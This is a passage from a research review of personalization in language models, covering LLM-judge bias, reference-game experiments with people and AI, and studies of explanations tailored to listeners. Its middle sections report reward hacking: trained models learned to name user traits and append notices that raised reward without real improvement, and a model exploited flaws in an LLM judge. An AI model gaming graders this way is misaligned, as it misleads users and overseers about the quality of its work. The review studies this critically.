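If a judge rewards answers that sound personal, a model should be able to get a high score while knowing nothing about the user. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, tested this with 100 ordinary prompts. They told Qwen3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no facts about the user. For comparison, they also told it just to be warm, gave it no instruction at all, and had a much smaller model answer the same prompts. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the answers on a scale from 1 to 10. It scored personalization once without any information about the user and once with a randomly chosen list of attributes:

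| Model and instruction | Quality | Personalization, judge has no profile | Personalization, judge has a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, no instruction | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, write as if you know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no instruction | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 |

When the judge had no user profile, pretending to adapt raised the personalization score from 1.90 to 8.89, even though the judge rated the answers' overall quality lower. Without a profile, a judge can't check whether an answer fits the user, so it can only score how personal the answer sounds. The experiment is a strong argument against using judges without profiles, but it doesn't show that a better-informed judge would make the same mistake.

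When the judge had the user's profile, it was misled much less, and the score rose only from 4.87 to 5.48. The score should not have risen at all, since the model had no information about the user. Warm answers scored just as well as those that falsely implied knowledge of the user, so part of the increase may reflect a general preference for friendliness. The larger model also scored 4.87 and the smaller one 3.41 when neither had any information about the user, probably because the larger one wrote better answers.

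Spohn and colleagues also tried giving the judge a fuller description of a person. The average score rose from 0.81 to 1.78, but 0.81 is below the minimum of the stated scale, so these figures are hard to interpret.

### Canceling the judge's bias

Spohn and colleagues' benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping, works even if the judge is biased. The judge scores ten narrow properties of an answer's style, such as how elaborate or casual it is, rather than personalization as a whole. The benchmark then randomly assigns preferences for these properties to different kinds of simulated user, so users who write enthusiastically might prefer elaborate answers in one run and dislike them in the next. Stereotypes about enthusiastic people therefore can't help the model, which has to learn the rule from training feedback and recognize the user's traits from earlier prompts.

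Each trait *a* is +1 if the user has it, −1 if the user has the opposite trait, and 0 if it doesn't apply. The random number *C* links a trait to a property of style, and *J* is the judge's score for that property. With one trait and one property, the reward is

> reward = C × a × J

Suppose that Maya writes enthusiastically (*a* = +1) and Tom writes drily (*a* = −1). *C* is equally likely to be +1, which means that enthusiastic users like elaborate answers and dry users dislike them, or −1, which means the reverse. A model that ignores its users gives both of them the same answer, and the judge scores it 8 for being elaborate. A model that has learned their preferences gives an answer that scores 9 to whoever likes elaborate answers and one that scores 2 to the other person. The scores are invented:

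| Rule | User | C × a | Reward for the same answer | Reward for tailored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = +1 | Maya | +1 | +8 | +9 |
| C = +1 | Tom | −1 | −8 | −2 |
| C = −1 | Maya | −1 | −8 | −2 |
| C = −1 | Tom | +1 | +8 | +9 |
| Average | | | 0 | 3.5 |

The model that ignores its users earns an average reward of zero, even if the judge is biased. If the judge scored the shared answer one point too high, the rewards would be +9 and −9, which still cancel. The result also doesn't depend on having two users with opposite traits, because Maya's rewards average zero across the two rules, and so do Tom's.

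The general proof uses the same idea. With many traits and properties, the reward is the sum of *C* × *a* × *J* over every pair of a trait and a property. If the model ignores the user's history, its answer can't depend on the random rule, so *C* is independent of both *a* and *J*. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages:

> average of (C × a × J) = (average of C) × (average of a × J) = 0 × (average of a × J) = 0

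Every term in the sum averages zero, so the total does too. The proof does not apply to a model that has learned the rule, because its answers depend on *C*. This is why only such a model can reliably score above zero.

Spohn and colleagues applied a similar correction to the answers that pretended to know the user. They scored each answer on the ten properties and replaced each score *s* with 11 − *s* half the time, at random. The average of *s* and 11 − *s* is always 5.5. These answers scored 5.42 after the correction, compared with 5.52 for the ordinary ones. This confirms that the correction works, but it isn't evidence that the judge has improved.

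Some systems did beat the generic answer on the benchmark. The most successful used a classifier to predict a user's favorite style from two earlier prompts, then told the model to write in that style. With Qwen3.5-27B, it beat the generic answer for about 64% of users, excluding ties (1.79 wins per loss). With four earlier prompts, this rose to 69% (2.21 wins per loss). The classifier had no stereotypes to rely on, so it must have picked up real information about the users from the way they wrote. This is evidence that the system adapted to its users, though the users were simulated and it adapted only its style.

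The benchmark doesn't test informational depth. Two of its ten properties, elaborateness and assuming no prior knowledge, come close, but the judge rates only how strongly an answer shows them, not which facts it contains. Researchers also couldn't easily extend the method to depth. A random rule makes sense for tastes, since an enthusiastic writer might like either short or long answers. But a pharmacist's knowledge of antibiotics isn't arbitrary, and a rule that sometimes gave pharmacists the needs of ten-year-olds would penalize a model for adapting sensibly. A listener-swap test avoids this problem because it keeps the real connection between listeners and their needs.

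### Whether training could teach the signal

If graders reward acknowledgments, training on their judgments might teach a model to produce them. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, watched something like this happen. They trained small Qwen2.5 models to write personalized answers, using a reward model, which is a model trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one a judge would prefer. In the usual design, the reward model gives each answer a single score *r*, and

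> chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose that mentioning the user's job adds one point to *r*. The reward model would then give an answer with the mention a 73% chance of being preferred over an otherwise identical one, and training would favor the mention. This example is hypothetical, but Zhu and colleagues report that their model learned to mention the user's traits explicitly and tended to add a short notice after the answer. These additions raised the reward considerably with little real improvement. This is direct evidence that training can teach a model to signal adaptation, although they illustrate it with a single case and don't say how often it occurred.

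Zhu and colleagues responded by training a different reward model, which has to write a critique of each answer before scoring the answer separately for helpfulness, personalization and naturalness. During training, the answering model also revised its answers in response to the critiques. The smaller of their two models improved its win rate against GPT-4o, corrected for answer length, from about 53% to 64%. The final judge was GPT-4.1, another language model, and the correction didn't cover any preference it might have for mentions, so some of the improvement could come from signaling adaptation more skillfully.

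Commercial chatbots may have learned to acknowledge their users in this way. This is a conjecture, but research on other tasks makes it plausible. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on math problems using an LLM judge. The model first exploited the flaw in the judge with the highest product of two rates: how often the model already produced that kind of answer and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. Both rates could be high for sentences such as "As a pharmacist, you will know", since models already write them and some judges give them higher scores. But nobody has measured these rates for acknowledgments before training and then checked whether acknowledgments became more common.

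Another possible explanation, besides training on graders' preferences, is that language models tend to reuse and extend whatever text is in the prompt. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) attributes excessive personalization mainly to this tendency, which it calls "attraction bias". In one of its examples, the stored profile describes a user who likes a lively home full of people, and the user now wants to buy something for a moody cat. A model may mention the lively home just because it is in the prompt. This would happen even if no grader had rewarded it, and it could explain why a long profile leads to so many irrelevant details.

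Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving a model the same profiles before and after training it on graders' preferences. If attraction bias is the main cause, acknowledgments should already be common before that training. If the graders are responsible, acknowledgments should become more common during it, and the increase should be smaller when researchers delete the acknowledgments before the grader sees the answers.

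Training on people's judgments can instead make a model better at selecting which user attributes are relevant. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, the model that had treated creativity as relevant to musical scales, on people's decisions about which attributes matter. The share of its selected attributes that people agreed with rose from 27% to 61%. After training, it reasoned that the question about scales asked for a basic definition, which shouldn't change because the user is creative. Teaching a model to recognize a good personalized answer was harder. Reward models trained on people's ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings, no better than the best untrained judge.

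## Building shared reference over a conversation

A user profile gives a model information about the listener before a conversation starts, and the conversation adds more. Once two speakers have agreed on a name for something, they can use the name without explaining it again. A model that keeps giving the full explanation isn't adapting to what its listener has just learned, even if it has adapted well to the listener's profession.

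Psychologists use repeated-reference tasks to study how people build this kind of common ground. In these tasks, partners refer to the same unfamiliar things several times. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, used tangrams, abstract figures that each combine the same seven simple shapes. Eight pairs of Stanford students sat with a screen between them. One student, the director, had 12 figures in a fixed order and described them one at a time. The other, the matcher, had to put an identical set in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times, with the figures in a new order each time.

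One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, the director called it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. A single description followed by something like "okay" was enough for 18% of the figures in the first round and 84% in the last. The pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures, so the shorter descriptions worked.

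Descriptions got shorter only partly because the matcher had fewer figures left to choose from as each round went on. In the first round, each figure took about 4.6 fewer words than the one before it. The number of remaining figures shrank in the same way in every round, but by the sixth the difference was only 0.4 words. By then, the partners had names that worked however many figures were left. Practice doesn't fully explain the shortening either, since Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite earlier research in which people shortened their descriptions only if the listener could speak in return.

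This convergence on the same words for the same thing is called lexical entrainment. It can make descriptions much shorter. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, describe a pair who needed 54 words and six turns to identify a figure in the first round but only four words and two turns in the sixth.

### When the partner changes

In 1996, Brennan and Clark introduced the term "conceptual pact" for the agreement behind such a name. Partners who say "the ice skater" have agreed, for now, to see the figure as a skater, while another pair might see a ballerina. Brennan and Clark found that even for common objects, people in different conversations chose the same term only about 10% of the time.

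They also studied names that become more specific than necessary. People who had said "penny loafer" to tell one shoe from another often kept saying it when there was only one shoe and "shoe" would have been enough. This isn't strong evidence of a pact by itself, since people often give more detail than they need to. But speakers were more likely to go back to "shoe" with a new partner, and the change of partner would not have mattered if they had simply gotten used to saying "penny loafer."

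Listeners also keep track of who agreed to what. In a later experiment, listeners worked with a speaker who repeatedly called an object "the shiny cylinder". Then either the same speaker or a new one called it "the silver pipe". Listeners were slower to find the object when the original speaker changed the name than when a new speaker did, apparently because they expected the original speaker to keep using the agreed name.

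A model can therefore fail either by continuing to describe a figure in full to a partner who knows its name, or by using the name with a new partner who has never heard it.

### Twelve baskets and four kinds of pair

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the task with people and GPT-5.2, using pictures of baskets instead of tangrams. (An LVLM is a large vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.) The director described 12 baskets in a typed chat, and the matcher picked them out of a set that included a few extras. Each of the 89 pairs completed four rounds with the same roles and the same 12 baskets, reordered each round. Participants knew that their partner was either a person or an AI, but not which.

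GPT-5.2 had the full history of the conversation. The researchers turned off its built-in reasoning so it would reply quickly, but the prompt still required a short plan before each message. This table shows the average change from one round to the next. An asterisk marks a trend unlikely to be due to chance.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy (percentage points) | Words | Turns | Content words in descriptions |
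|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 32 | +4.0* | −74.9* | −4.1* | −36.6* |
| AI and AI | 18 | −5.3* | +10.6 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| AI and human | 17 | −15.3* | −24.7 | +0.2 | −37.3* |
| Human and AI | 22 | −1.1 | −129.1 | −5.7* | −32.0* |

Only the human pairs became both more accurate and more efficient. Their accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%, while the AI pairs' accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. The AI pairs used about 1,355 words in the first round, roughly three times as many as the human pairs, and 1,384 in the last.

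The pairs with an AI director and a human matcher started at 85%, and the trend implies a drop of about 46 points by the fourth round. One cause was that the AI director sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order after the first round. In one conversation, it described a basket that the matcher had already placed. When the matcher pointed this out, it replied "Got it" but didn't move on to the right basket. Losing its place isn't a failure to adapt to this matcher, since it would have caused errors with any listener, but ignoring the correction is closer to one.

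When a person directed and the AI matched, first-round accuracy was lower than in any other pairing, and it didn't improve. These conversations also took the most words and turns. The human directors shortened their descriptions, but much of the conversation consisted of confirmations.

The AI matchers tended to repeat the whole description and ask about it, whereas human matchers typed "done" or "got it". In one AI pair, the matcher asked about the lid of the same picnic basket in rounds 1, 2 and 4. The director said yes each time, but its description in round 4 was about as detailed as in round 1. Like acknowledgments, these confirmations make the model look attentive without changing what it says next. Sometimes the matcher chose the wrong basket even after asking for and receiving confirmation.

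The instructions probably encouraged the models to check every basket. The director was told to get the matcher to confirm each one, and the matcher was asked to write a confirmation question even when only one basket seemed to fit. Research cited by Zeng and colleagues found that in ordinary chat logs, language models start this kind of checking far less often than people do, so checking every basket may be a response to the prompt more than a general habit.

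### What the overlap score measures

To measure how much of a description came from the previous round, Zeng and colleagues divided the number of repeated content words by the length of the new description:

> overlap = content words shared with the previous description ÷ content words in the new description

Content words exclude words like "the" and "with". Suppose a director first says "tall open hamper with small loop handles", which has six content words. The next table compares three possible descriptions for the following round. It includes another common measure, the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both descriptions divided by the number that appear in at least one.

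| Description in the next round | Content words | Overlap | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall open hamper with small loop handles | 6 | 6/6 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 |
| Hamper with loop handles | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Tall open hamper with small loop handles, dark rim and wide base | 10 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

The first two descriptions both get a perfect overlap score, but only the second is shorter. The score is therefore the same whether a director has settled on a compact name or copies out the full description every time. The Jaccard index differs between the two, but it is higher for the copied description.

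Between rounds, descriptions of the same basket had a word overlap of more than 0.5 for human pairs and about 0.6 for AI pairs. The AI pairs used about 446 content words per round, or 37 per basket, so about 15 words in each repeated description were new, even though the matcher had usually found that basket before.

When the AI directed a human matcher, its descriptions got shorter, mostly in the second round. But the overlap in wording between rounds also fell, so the AI was replacing its wording and not just trimming it. This is a problem for the matcher, who may wonder whether a new description refers to a different basket.

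### Runs with reasoning turned on

GPT-5.2 was much more accurate in later rounds when it could reason before replying. Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI pairs at three levels of reasoning:

| Reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 92.2% | 90.1% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Low | 100% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
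| High | 91.7% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |

They see no evidence of growing common ground here because accuracy didn't rise steadily. But a pair that starts at 92% or 100% has little or no room to improve. Average accuracy across the three levels of reasoning was 94% in both the first and last rounds, so the decline in the main experiment may come from running the model without reasoning.

These runs are weak evidence because the researchers ran each condition at most twice, and one basket accounts for 8.3 percentage points in a single run. Still, all three levels ended at least 15 points above the average for the main experiment.

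Reasoning did not reliably make the descriptions shorter. With high reasoning, they fell from 663 content words in the first round to 327 in the last, which looks a lot like human entrainment. With medium reasoning, they grew from 361 to 540. Conversations ran to more than 1,100 words per round at every reasoning level. Reasoning therefore seems to help the model avoid errors more than it saves its partner's time.

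GPT-5.2 usually did worse when paired with a different model than with a copy of itself. With Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell to 50% by the last round, whichever model directed. With Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy ended at 8% when one model directed and 63% when the other did. Two copies of the same model may understand each other partly because they describe pictures in the same way, an advantage they don't have with other models or with people.

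### Success without shorter descriptions

Earlier models also had trouble being brief. According to Zeng and colleagues, Hua and Artzi found in 2024 that models could often interpret a partner's increasingly short descriptions but were worse at producing short ones. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) found a similar gap in other tasks in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* Many models were better at judging whether a response suited its context than at writing one that did.

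*Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) had three models each play 50 games of PhotoBook against copies of themselves. Each partner has three photographs, and the two have to work out which ones they share. Human pairs scored 16.6 out of 18 and used 338 words over 74 turns, or about five words per turn. GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 and used 800 words over 15 turns, or about 55 per turn. The other two models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored lower.

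All three models adapted a little, introducing fewer new words as the game went on, though the decline was steepest for people. The models' scores are harder to interpret because GPT-4.1 often gained points by copying its partner's guesses in rounds where both happened to have the same correct answers.

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) report much better results for AI pairs. They used GPT-5 with low reasoning and gave it the same instructions as the human participants, plus directions for formatting its replies. Partners took turns describing ten tangrams, each of which came up once in each of five blocks. The partner choosing the figure couldn't ask questions, but both partners saw the correct figure after every choice.

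| Measure, first block to last | Human pairs | AI pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% to 93% | 56% to 99% | 54% to about 70% |
| Words per description | 20 to 6 | 58 to 56 | About 30 in the last block |
| Jaccard index | 0.23 to 0.43 | About twice the human figure in the last block | 0.23 to 0.30 |

The AI pairs were more accurate than the human pairs by the end. Their accuracy rose by 30 points between the first block and the second, which is good evidence that the models used what had happened earlier in the game. If they had succeeded only because two copies of GPT-5 describe figures alike, they should have done well from the start. But the AI pairs hardly shortened their messages.

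The low accuracy of the mixed pairs may have to do with how people and models see the figures. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, classified 68% of the descriptions from human pairs as analogies, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5% of those from AI pairs. The AI pairs mostly described triangles and angles, or combined these with an analogy.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. With this prompt, AI pairs were brief, accurate and consistent. The researchers had developed the prompt using games between AI pairs, so this success isn't surprising, but it shows that the model can use short names.

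With human partners, the new prompt made the messages about as short as those of human pairs, but accuracy improved only slightly and stayed well below the human level. People still rated this version as adapting to them more than the ordinary version did, and 59% thought it was human, compared with 12% for the ordinary version. As with acknowledgments, the change improved people's impression of the model more than its usefulness as a partner.

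### Whether the shared words depend on the partner

Two partners can use the same words without having influenced each other, because there are few ways to describe a yellow triangle. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* by creating artificial pairs from the transcripts of real ones. They matched a round from one pair with a round in which another pair described the same shape at about the same point in the game. Both speakers had experience with the shape but not with each other. If partners converge because of their history together, real pairs should share more words than artificial ones.

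The human transcripts came from 42 pairs in an existing collection. About one in five turns in the real conversations contained a word or phrase that both partners used for the shape, and the odds of this were almost seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. For 45 pairs of GPT-5 models with high reasoning, 98% of turns contained such a word or phrase in both real and artificial pairs, so the result gives no evidence that the models' shared words depended on their shared history.

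This doesn't quite prove the history had no effect. GPT-5 used about 59 words per turn, and people used about seven. Almost any 59-word turn will include something the partner has also said, so the score can't go much higher for real pairs. Counting only unusual phrases, such as a nickname for a figure, would be a more sensitive test. Wang and colleagues also measured how much shared wording each round contained, and found a modest difference between real and artificial AI pairs in the middle rounds.

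By the last part of the game, human pairs used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while AI pairs used about 90% as many. The AI pairs had less opportunity to shorten their descriptions because they referred to each shape only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. But people were already briefer by the second mention.

### Vision, instructions or the listener

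Weak vision explains some failures. When Wang and colleagues were choosing a model for their experiment, Llama 3.2 Vision could read the labels on the shapes only 19% of the time. But weak vision doesn't explain well why newer models fail to shorten their descriptions. AI pairs using GPT-5.2 placed 92% of the baskets correctly in the first round, so they could usually tell the baskets apart. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) also reports that leading models have trouble forming shared shorthand in text-only tasks.

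Vision could still contribute to the poor results with human partners, since two copies of a model may see the figures in a way that people don't. *TRACE* (2026) isolates matching a single description to a tangram, with no conversation to track. A similar test could use the human directors' messages. If a model can't match a person's detailed first description to the right figure, the problem is in how it sees or interprets the figure. If it succeeds with the first description but fails with "the ice skater" three rounds later, even when given the conversation, it is probably not using the shared history.

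The instructions are a more serious concern in the basket experiment. At the start of each round, the prompt told GPT-5.2 that feedback from the previous round showed "DIFFERENT baskets". The order had changed, as the prompt also warned, but the 12 baskets were the same in all four rounds. Given that information, describing every basket from scratch would have been reasonable. The prompt also told the director to list and emphasize each basket's distinguishing features.

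Zeng and colleagues tried a simpler prompt, and accuracy still fell from 100% to 75%. But they mention removing only the rules about communication and the request for a written plan, so the sentence about different baskets may have remained. A better check would be to tell the model that the baskets are the same and that its partner remembers them.

GPT-5 also stayed wordy in the tangram game of Jones and colleagues, where it had the same instructions as people, so misleading instructions can't be the whole explanation. A likely reason is that long messages take a model no effort. A person has to type every word, so a shorter name saves both partners effort. A brief instruction was enough to shorten GPT-5's messages, so their length doesn't prove that the model had lost track of what its partner knew. It may have had that information without using it, as sometimes happens with what models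 infer about a user's expertise.

People reused more of a description if it had worked the last time, and so did GPT-5 when the matcher was another copy of itself. With a human matcher, GPT-5 showed no reliable difference, which is the strongest evidence that it has a problem tracking the listener. But it did reuse more of a successful description with the prompt that asked for short analogies, so even this problem may depend on the instructions.

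None of these experiments gave a model a new partner halfway through, which would test partner tracking directly. After several rounds with one matcher, the experimenter would tell the model that a stranger had taken over. A model that tracks its listener should go back to a fuller description for the stranger, and use the short name again if the first matcher returns.

### Training models to be brief

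Most models don't develop shorter shared references by themselves, but they can be trained to. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained models on simulated reference games that rewarded both success and brevity. When these models then played with people, their messages became up to 41% shorter over the game, while success increased by 15%. People also responded faster. Rewarding only success or only brevity wasn't enough to produce this behavior.

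A model rewarded only for successful communication can add every detail that might help, while one rewarded only for brevity can send a single useless word. When a model is rewarded for both, its best strategy is to be brief where the shared history lets the listener still understand.

*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* presents a method for training language models on examples of people developing shared shorthand. Zeng and colleagues report that this training made the models' messages up to 26% shorter in a version of the word-guessing game Taboo. The trained models still formed less shared shorthand than people did.

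A model can also learn from the point at which a listener understands. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, used eye-tracking recordings to train a model that predicts where a person will look in a photograph after each word of a description. They then trained a second model to write descriptions. One of the several reward methods they tried rewarded only the words up to the moment when the predicted gaze reached the right object, because any later words had probably come too late to help.

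This approach reduced descriptions from an average of 15.4 words to as few as 4.0, and human listeners' success rose from 75.2% to as much as 80.0%. Training with a simulated listener that didn't predict gaze raised success to as much as 86%, but descriptions grew to as many as 24.4 words. Because each object came up only once, the model learned what a typical viewer needs, not what a particular partner already knows, and it would presumably give the same description to someone who had already discussed the object at length.

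### Partners who know different things

In the games with baskets and tangrams, both partners can see the target. In many real conversations, the partners have different information. A patient knows the symptoms, a pharmacist knows the drugs, and each has to work out what the other doesn't know. People find this difficult too, as when speakers under time pressure mention a shape that only they can see.

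*Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studies language models in a text-only building game. Three directors each have a different side view of a target structure made of large Lego blocks. A builder who can't see the target has to build it from their instructions. All four can see the board. Because the views are described in text, errors in visual perception can't explain failures.

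The researchers measured how much closer the structure got to completion in 20 turns. The results for GPT-4.1-mini were:

| Players and information | Progress (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One builder who has all three views | 62.4 ± 6.0 |
| Three directors and a builder who all have every view | 10.1 ± 4.6 |
| Three directors with one view each, and a builder with none | 5.8 ± 1.6 |

VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that communication creates a large problem and that giving the models different information makes it worse. The first comparison isn't entirely fair, because the single builder also got a list of three legal moves based on the real target. The second difference is 4.3 points, which is less than the margin of error on the 10.1 figure alone. The experiment therefore shows that these models cooperate badly, but it can't show how much of the failure comes from the differences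 in their information.

The builder's moves succeeded more often when directors described the color, size and position of blocks correctly, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. Longer messages from an untrained Qwen model tended to lead GPT-4.1-mini to more failed moves. Directors also kept giving instructions about their own side of the structure after it was complete, and following these instructions made a failed move more likely. Everyone could see the board, so the directors had the information they needed to stay quiet or help with another side.

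A newer model gave somewhat better instructions. When the builder was GPT-4.1-mini and had no extra help, progress was 5.4 points with GPT-5.4-mini directors and 1.4 points with GPT-4.1-mini directors. This resembles good audience design, because a less capable listener could do more with the newer model's instructions. Both are small models, though, and the strongest models available at the end of 2026 might do much better.

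The researchers also prompted the builder to consider whether each instruction was true, relevant, clear and informative enough. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the prompt raised progress from 5.8 to 8.7 points when the builder also had a tool that estimated how much each possible move would help. Without the tool, the same prompt left the structure no closer to completion than at the start (−0.1 points).

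## Whether listeners understand more

A change in content can fit a description of the listener without helping them understand, as in the explanation of DNA for game developers that was mostly about code. To find out whether an adapted explanation works, someone has to test what the listener understands after reading it. Two easier measures, the listener's satisfaction and their sense that the answer suited them, often replace such a test, but either can rise while understanding stays the same or falls.

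### Experts who knew what the listener knew

The clearest evidence that adaptation improves understanding comes from people explaining things to other people. Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2004), in *Can Experts Benefit from Information about a Layperson's Knowledge*, paired 60 advanced computer science students, as experts, with 60 psychology and humanities students, as laypeople. Each layperson sent an expert the same six written questions, such as why a printer printed only one frame of a web page and how to fix it, and could ask any number of follow-up questions.

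Some of the experts saw the layperson's results on tests of computer and internet knowledge, including how well the layperson understood two technical terms relevant to the current question. Others saw no results, or saw results drawn at random from earlier participants. The laypeople wrote their own answers to the six questions before and after the conversation, and raters who didn't know which group each layperson was in scored the answers from 0 to 3.

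| What the expert saw | Average score afterwards | Gain | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate information | 1.97 | 1.52 | 2.15 |
| No information | 1.66 | 0.99 | 4.35 |
| Random information | 1.37 | 0.80 | 4.70 |

The laypeople learned more only when the expert's information about them was true. The random results didn't help, although they too might have reminded the expert to explain things carefully. The benefit therefore came from adapting to the individual and not just from being aware of a listener.

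The advantage is somewhat smaller than the gains suggest, because the laypeople whose experts had accurate information started with slightly lower scores. Afterwards they scored 0.31 points higher than those whose experts had no information. But they did so with half as many follow-up questions, which gave their experts fewer chances to repair a bad explanation. The difference between giving experts random information and giving them none is small enough to be due to chance.

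Wittwer (2005), in *Improving Instructional Explanations in Netbased Communication Between Experts and Laypersons*, examined what happens when experts pitch their explanations too high or too low for laypeople. All 45 laypeople had knowledge scores in the middle range for non-experts. The experts saw either the real scores or scores shifted two points up or down on a six-point scale.

| Average per pair | Accurate scores | Scores too high | Scores too low |
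|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gained (out of 18) | 8.47 | 6.23 | 6.37 |
| Questions about something the expert had said | 0.67 | 2.40 | 0.87 |
| Questions asking for further information | 0.73 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Technical terms in the expert's answers | 15.6 | 19.9 | 11.1 |

The laypeople learned about a quarter less when experts overestimated or underestimated their knowledge. Those who were overestimated asked many more questions about what the expert meant, while those who were underestimated rarely had trouble following the explanation. A chatbot that simplifies everything to be safe could also leave its users learning less, and they might not notice because each answer would seem clear.

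This experiment is only part of a cross-matching test. Some listeners got explanations meant for people who knew more or less than they did, but the experiment included only one kind of listener. Explanations aimed at the middle might also have been best for beginners and advanced users, in which case the match between explanation and listener wouldn't explain the result.

In a third experiment, with 36 pairs, Wittwer examined how accurate information about the laypeople changed the experts' answers. Laypeople again learned more when the expert had this information (a gain of 1.67 out of 3, compared with 1.20). On average, experts with and without it gave the same mix of definitions, technical processes, characteristics and context. But experts who had it explained more technical processes to the more knowledgeable listeners (a correlation of 0.60), and gave the less knowledgeable ones more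 comparisons and context. With 18 pairs in each condition, that correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Still, a study that compared only the average answers could miss this kind of adaptation completely.

### When help gets in the way

Guidance that helps novices, such as a simple explanation, can hinder people who already know the subject. Education researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. The usual explanation involves working memory, which can hold only a small amount of information at once. Novices can easily have too much to keep track of, so guidance that organizes the material helps them. Experts already know how the material fits together. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a summary of the research, points out that they still have to process the guidance, which takes up working memory without telling them anything new.

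The listener's knowledge of the subject is what counts here. In *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, Kalyuga ties the effect of a teaching technique to what the learner knows about the domain.

Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and others of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge learned more with strong support than with weak support, by 0.505 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with strong support would do better than about 69% of novices with weak support. Learners with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with weak support, by 0.428 standard deviations.

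These two differences resemble the two bracketed terms in the cross-matching formula, and both are positive. So matching instruction to what people know can improve learning for both groups. The effect was largest in higher education and smaller in languages and the humanities. It may also be smaller for chatbots' answers, because "support" in these studies includes how much structure a lesson has, not just how an explanation is written.

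### Summaries for different readers

August, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Audience* (which shares its title with the earlier paper by Rooein and colleagues), tested whether readers with different backgrounds benefit from different texts. They prepared three versions of a summary for each of ten scientific papers that had been popular on Reddit. The most complex version consisted of sentences from the paper. In the first study, a science writer wrote the simplest version for a high-school student and the middle one for a college-educated adult. In the second, GPT-3 generated both.

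Both the writer and GPT-3 were free to leave things out. In the third study, GPT-3.5 rewrote the original one sentence at a time and was instructed to explain details instead of removing them. About 200 people took part in each study, and everyone read one summary per level, each about a different paper.

The table compares the simplest version with the original sentences, which averaged 483 words. People who had never heard of the topic rated both on scales from 1 to 5, and the last two rows show how much higher they rated the simplest version.

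| Simplest version | Science writer | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5, keeping details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information kept from the original | 48% | 42% | 98% |
| Length in words | 359 | 259 | 1,005 |
| Advantage in ease of reading | 1.49 | 1.64 | 0.36 |
| Advantage in confidence of having understood | 1.16 | 1.10 | 0.42 |

In the first two studies, the simplest version had plainer wording but also less than half the information, so either could explain why newcomers preferred it. The third study kept the information nearly constant, and the advantage was much smaller. The remaining advantage must come from the plainer wording and the added explanations.

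This contrast separates simplifying by explaining from simplifying by leaving things out, but it can't show whether newcomers benefit mainly from less information or from less text. The third study's simplest version was more than twice as long as the original, and the extra reading may have canceled out some of the benefit of plainer wording.

Readers who knew more about a topic gave all three versions similar ratings. August and colleagues conclude that simple summaries still have a drawback for these readers, because the readers skipped more of the text. Each summary had five sections that readers had to click to open. The most knowledgeable readers left 0.68 more sections unopened in the simplest version than in the original in the first study, and 0.90 more in the second.

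This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The first figure rests on only 26 responses across the three versions. In the second study, 54 of 573 responses claimed that the reader had written research papers on the topic, compared with none of 597 in the first study and 5 of 609 in the third. The topics ranged from public policy to nanotechnology, so many of those claims were probably false or careless. The second study was also the only one that didn't require participants to have "master" status on the recruitment site. In the third study, skipping increased significantly only among moderately knowledgeable readers, and only for the middle version, not the simplest one.

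Readers also rated their familiarity with a topic after reading about it. A clear summary could have led some newcomers to overrate their familiarity and be grouped with more knowledgeable readers, which would make the comparison between groups less reliable.

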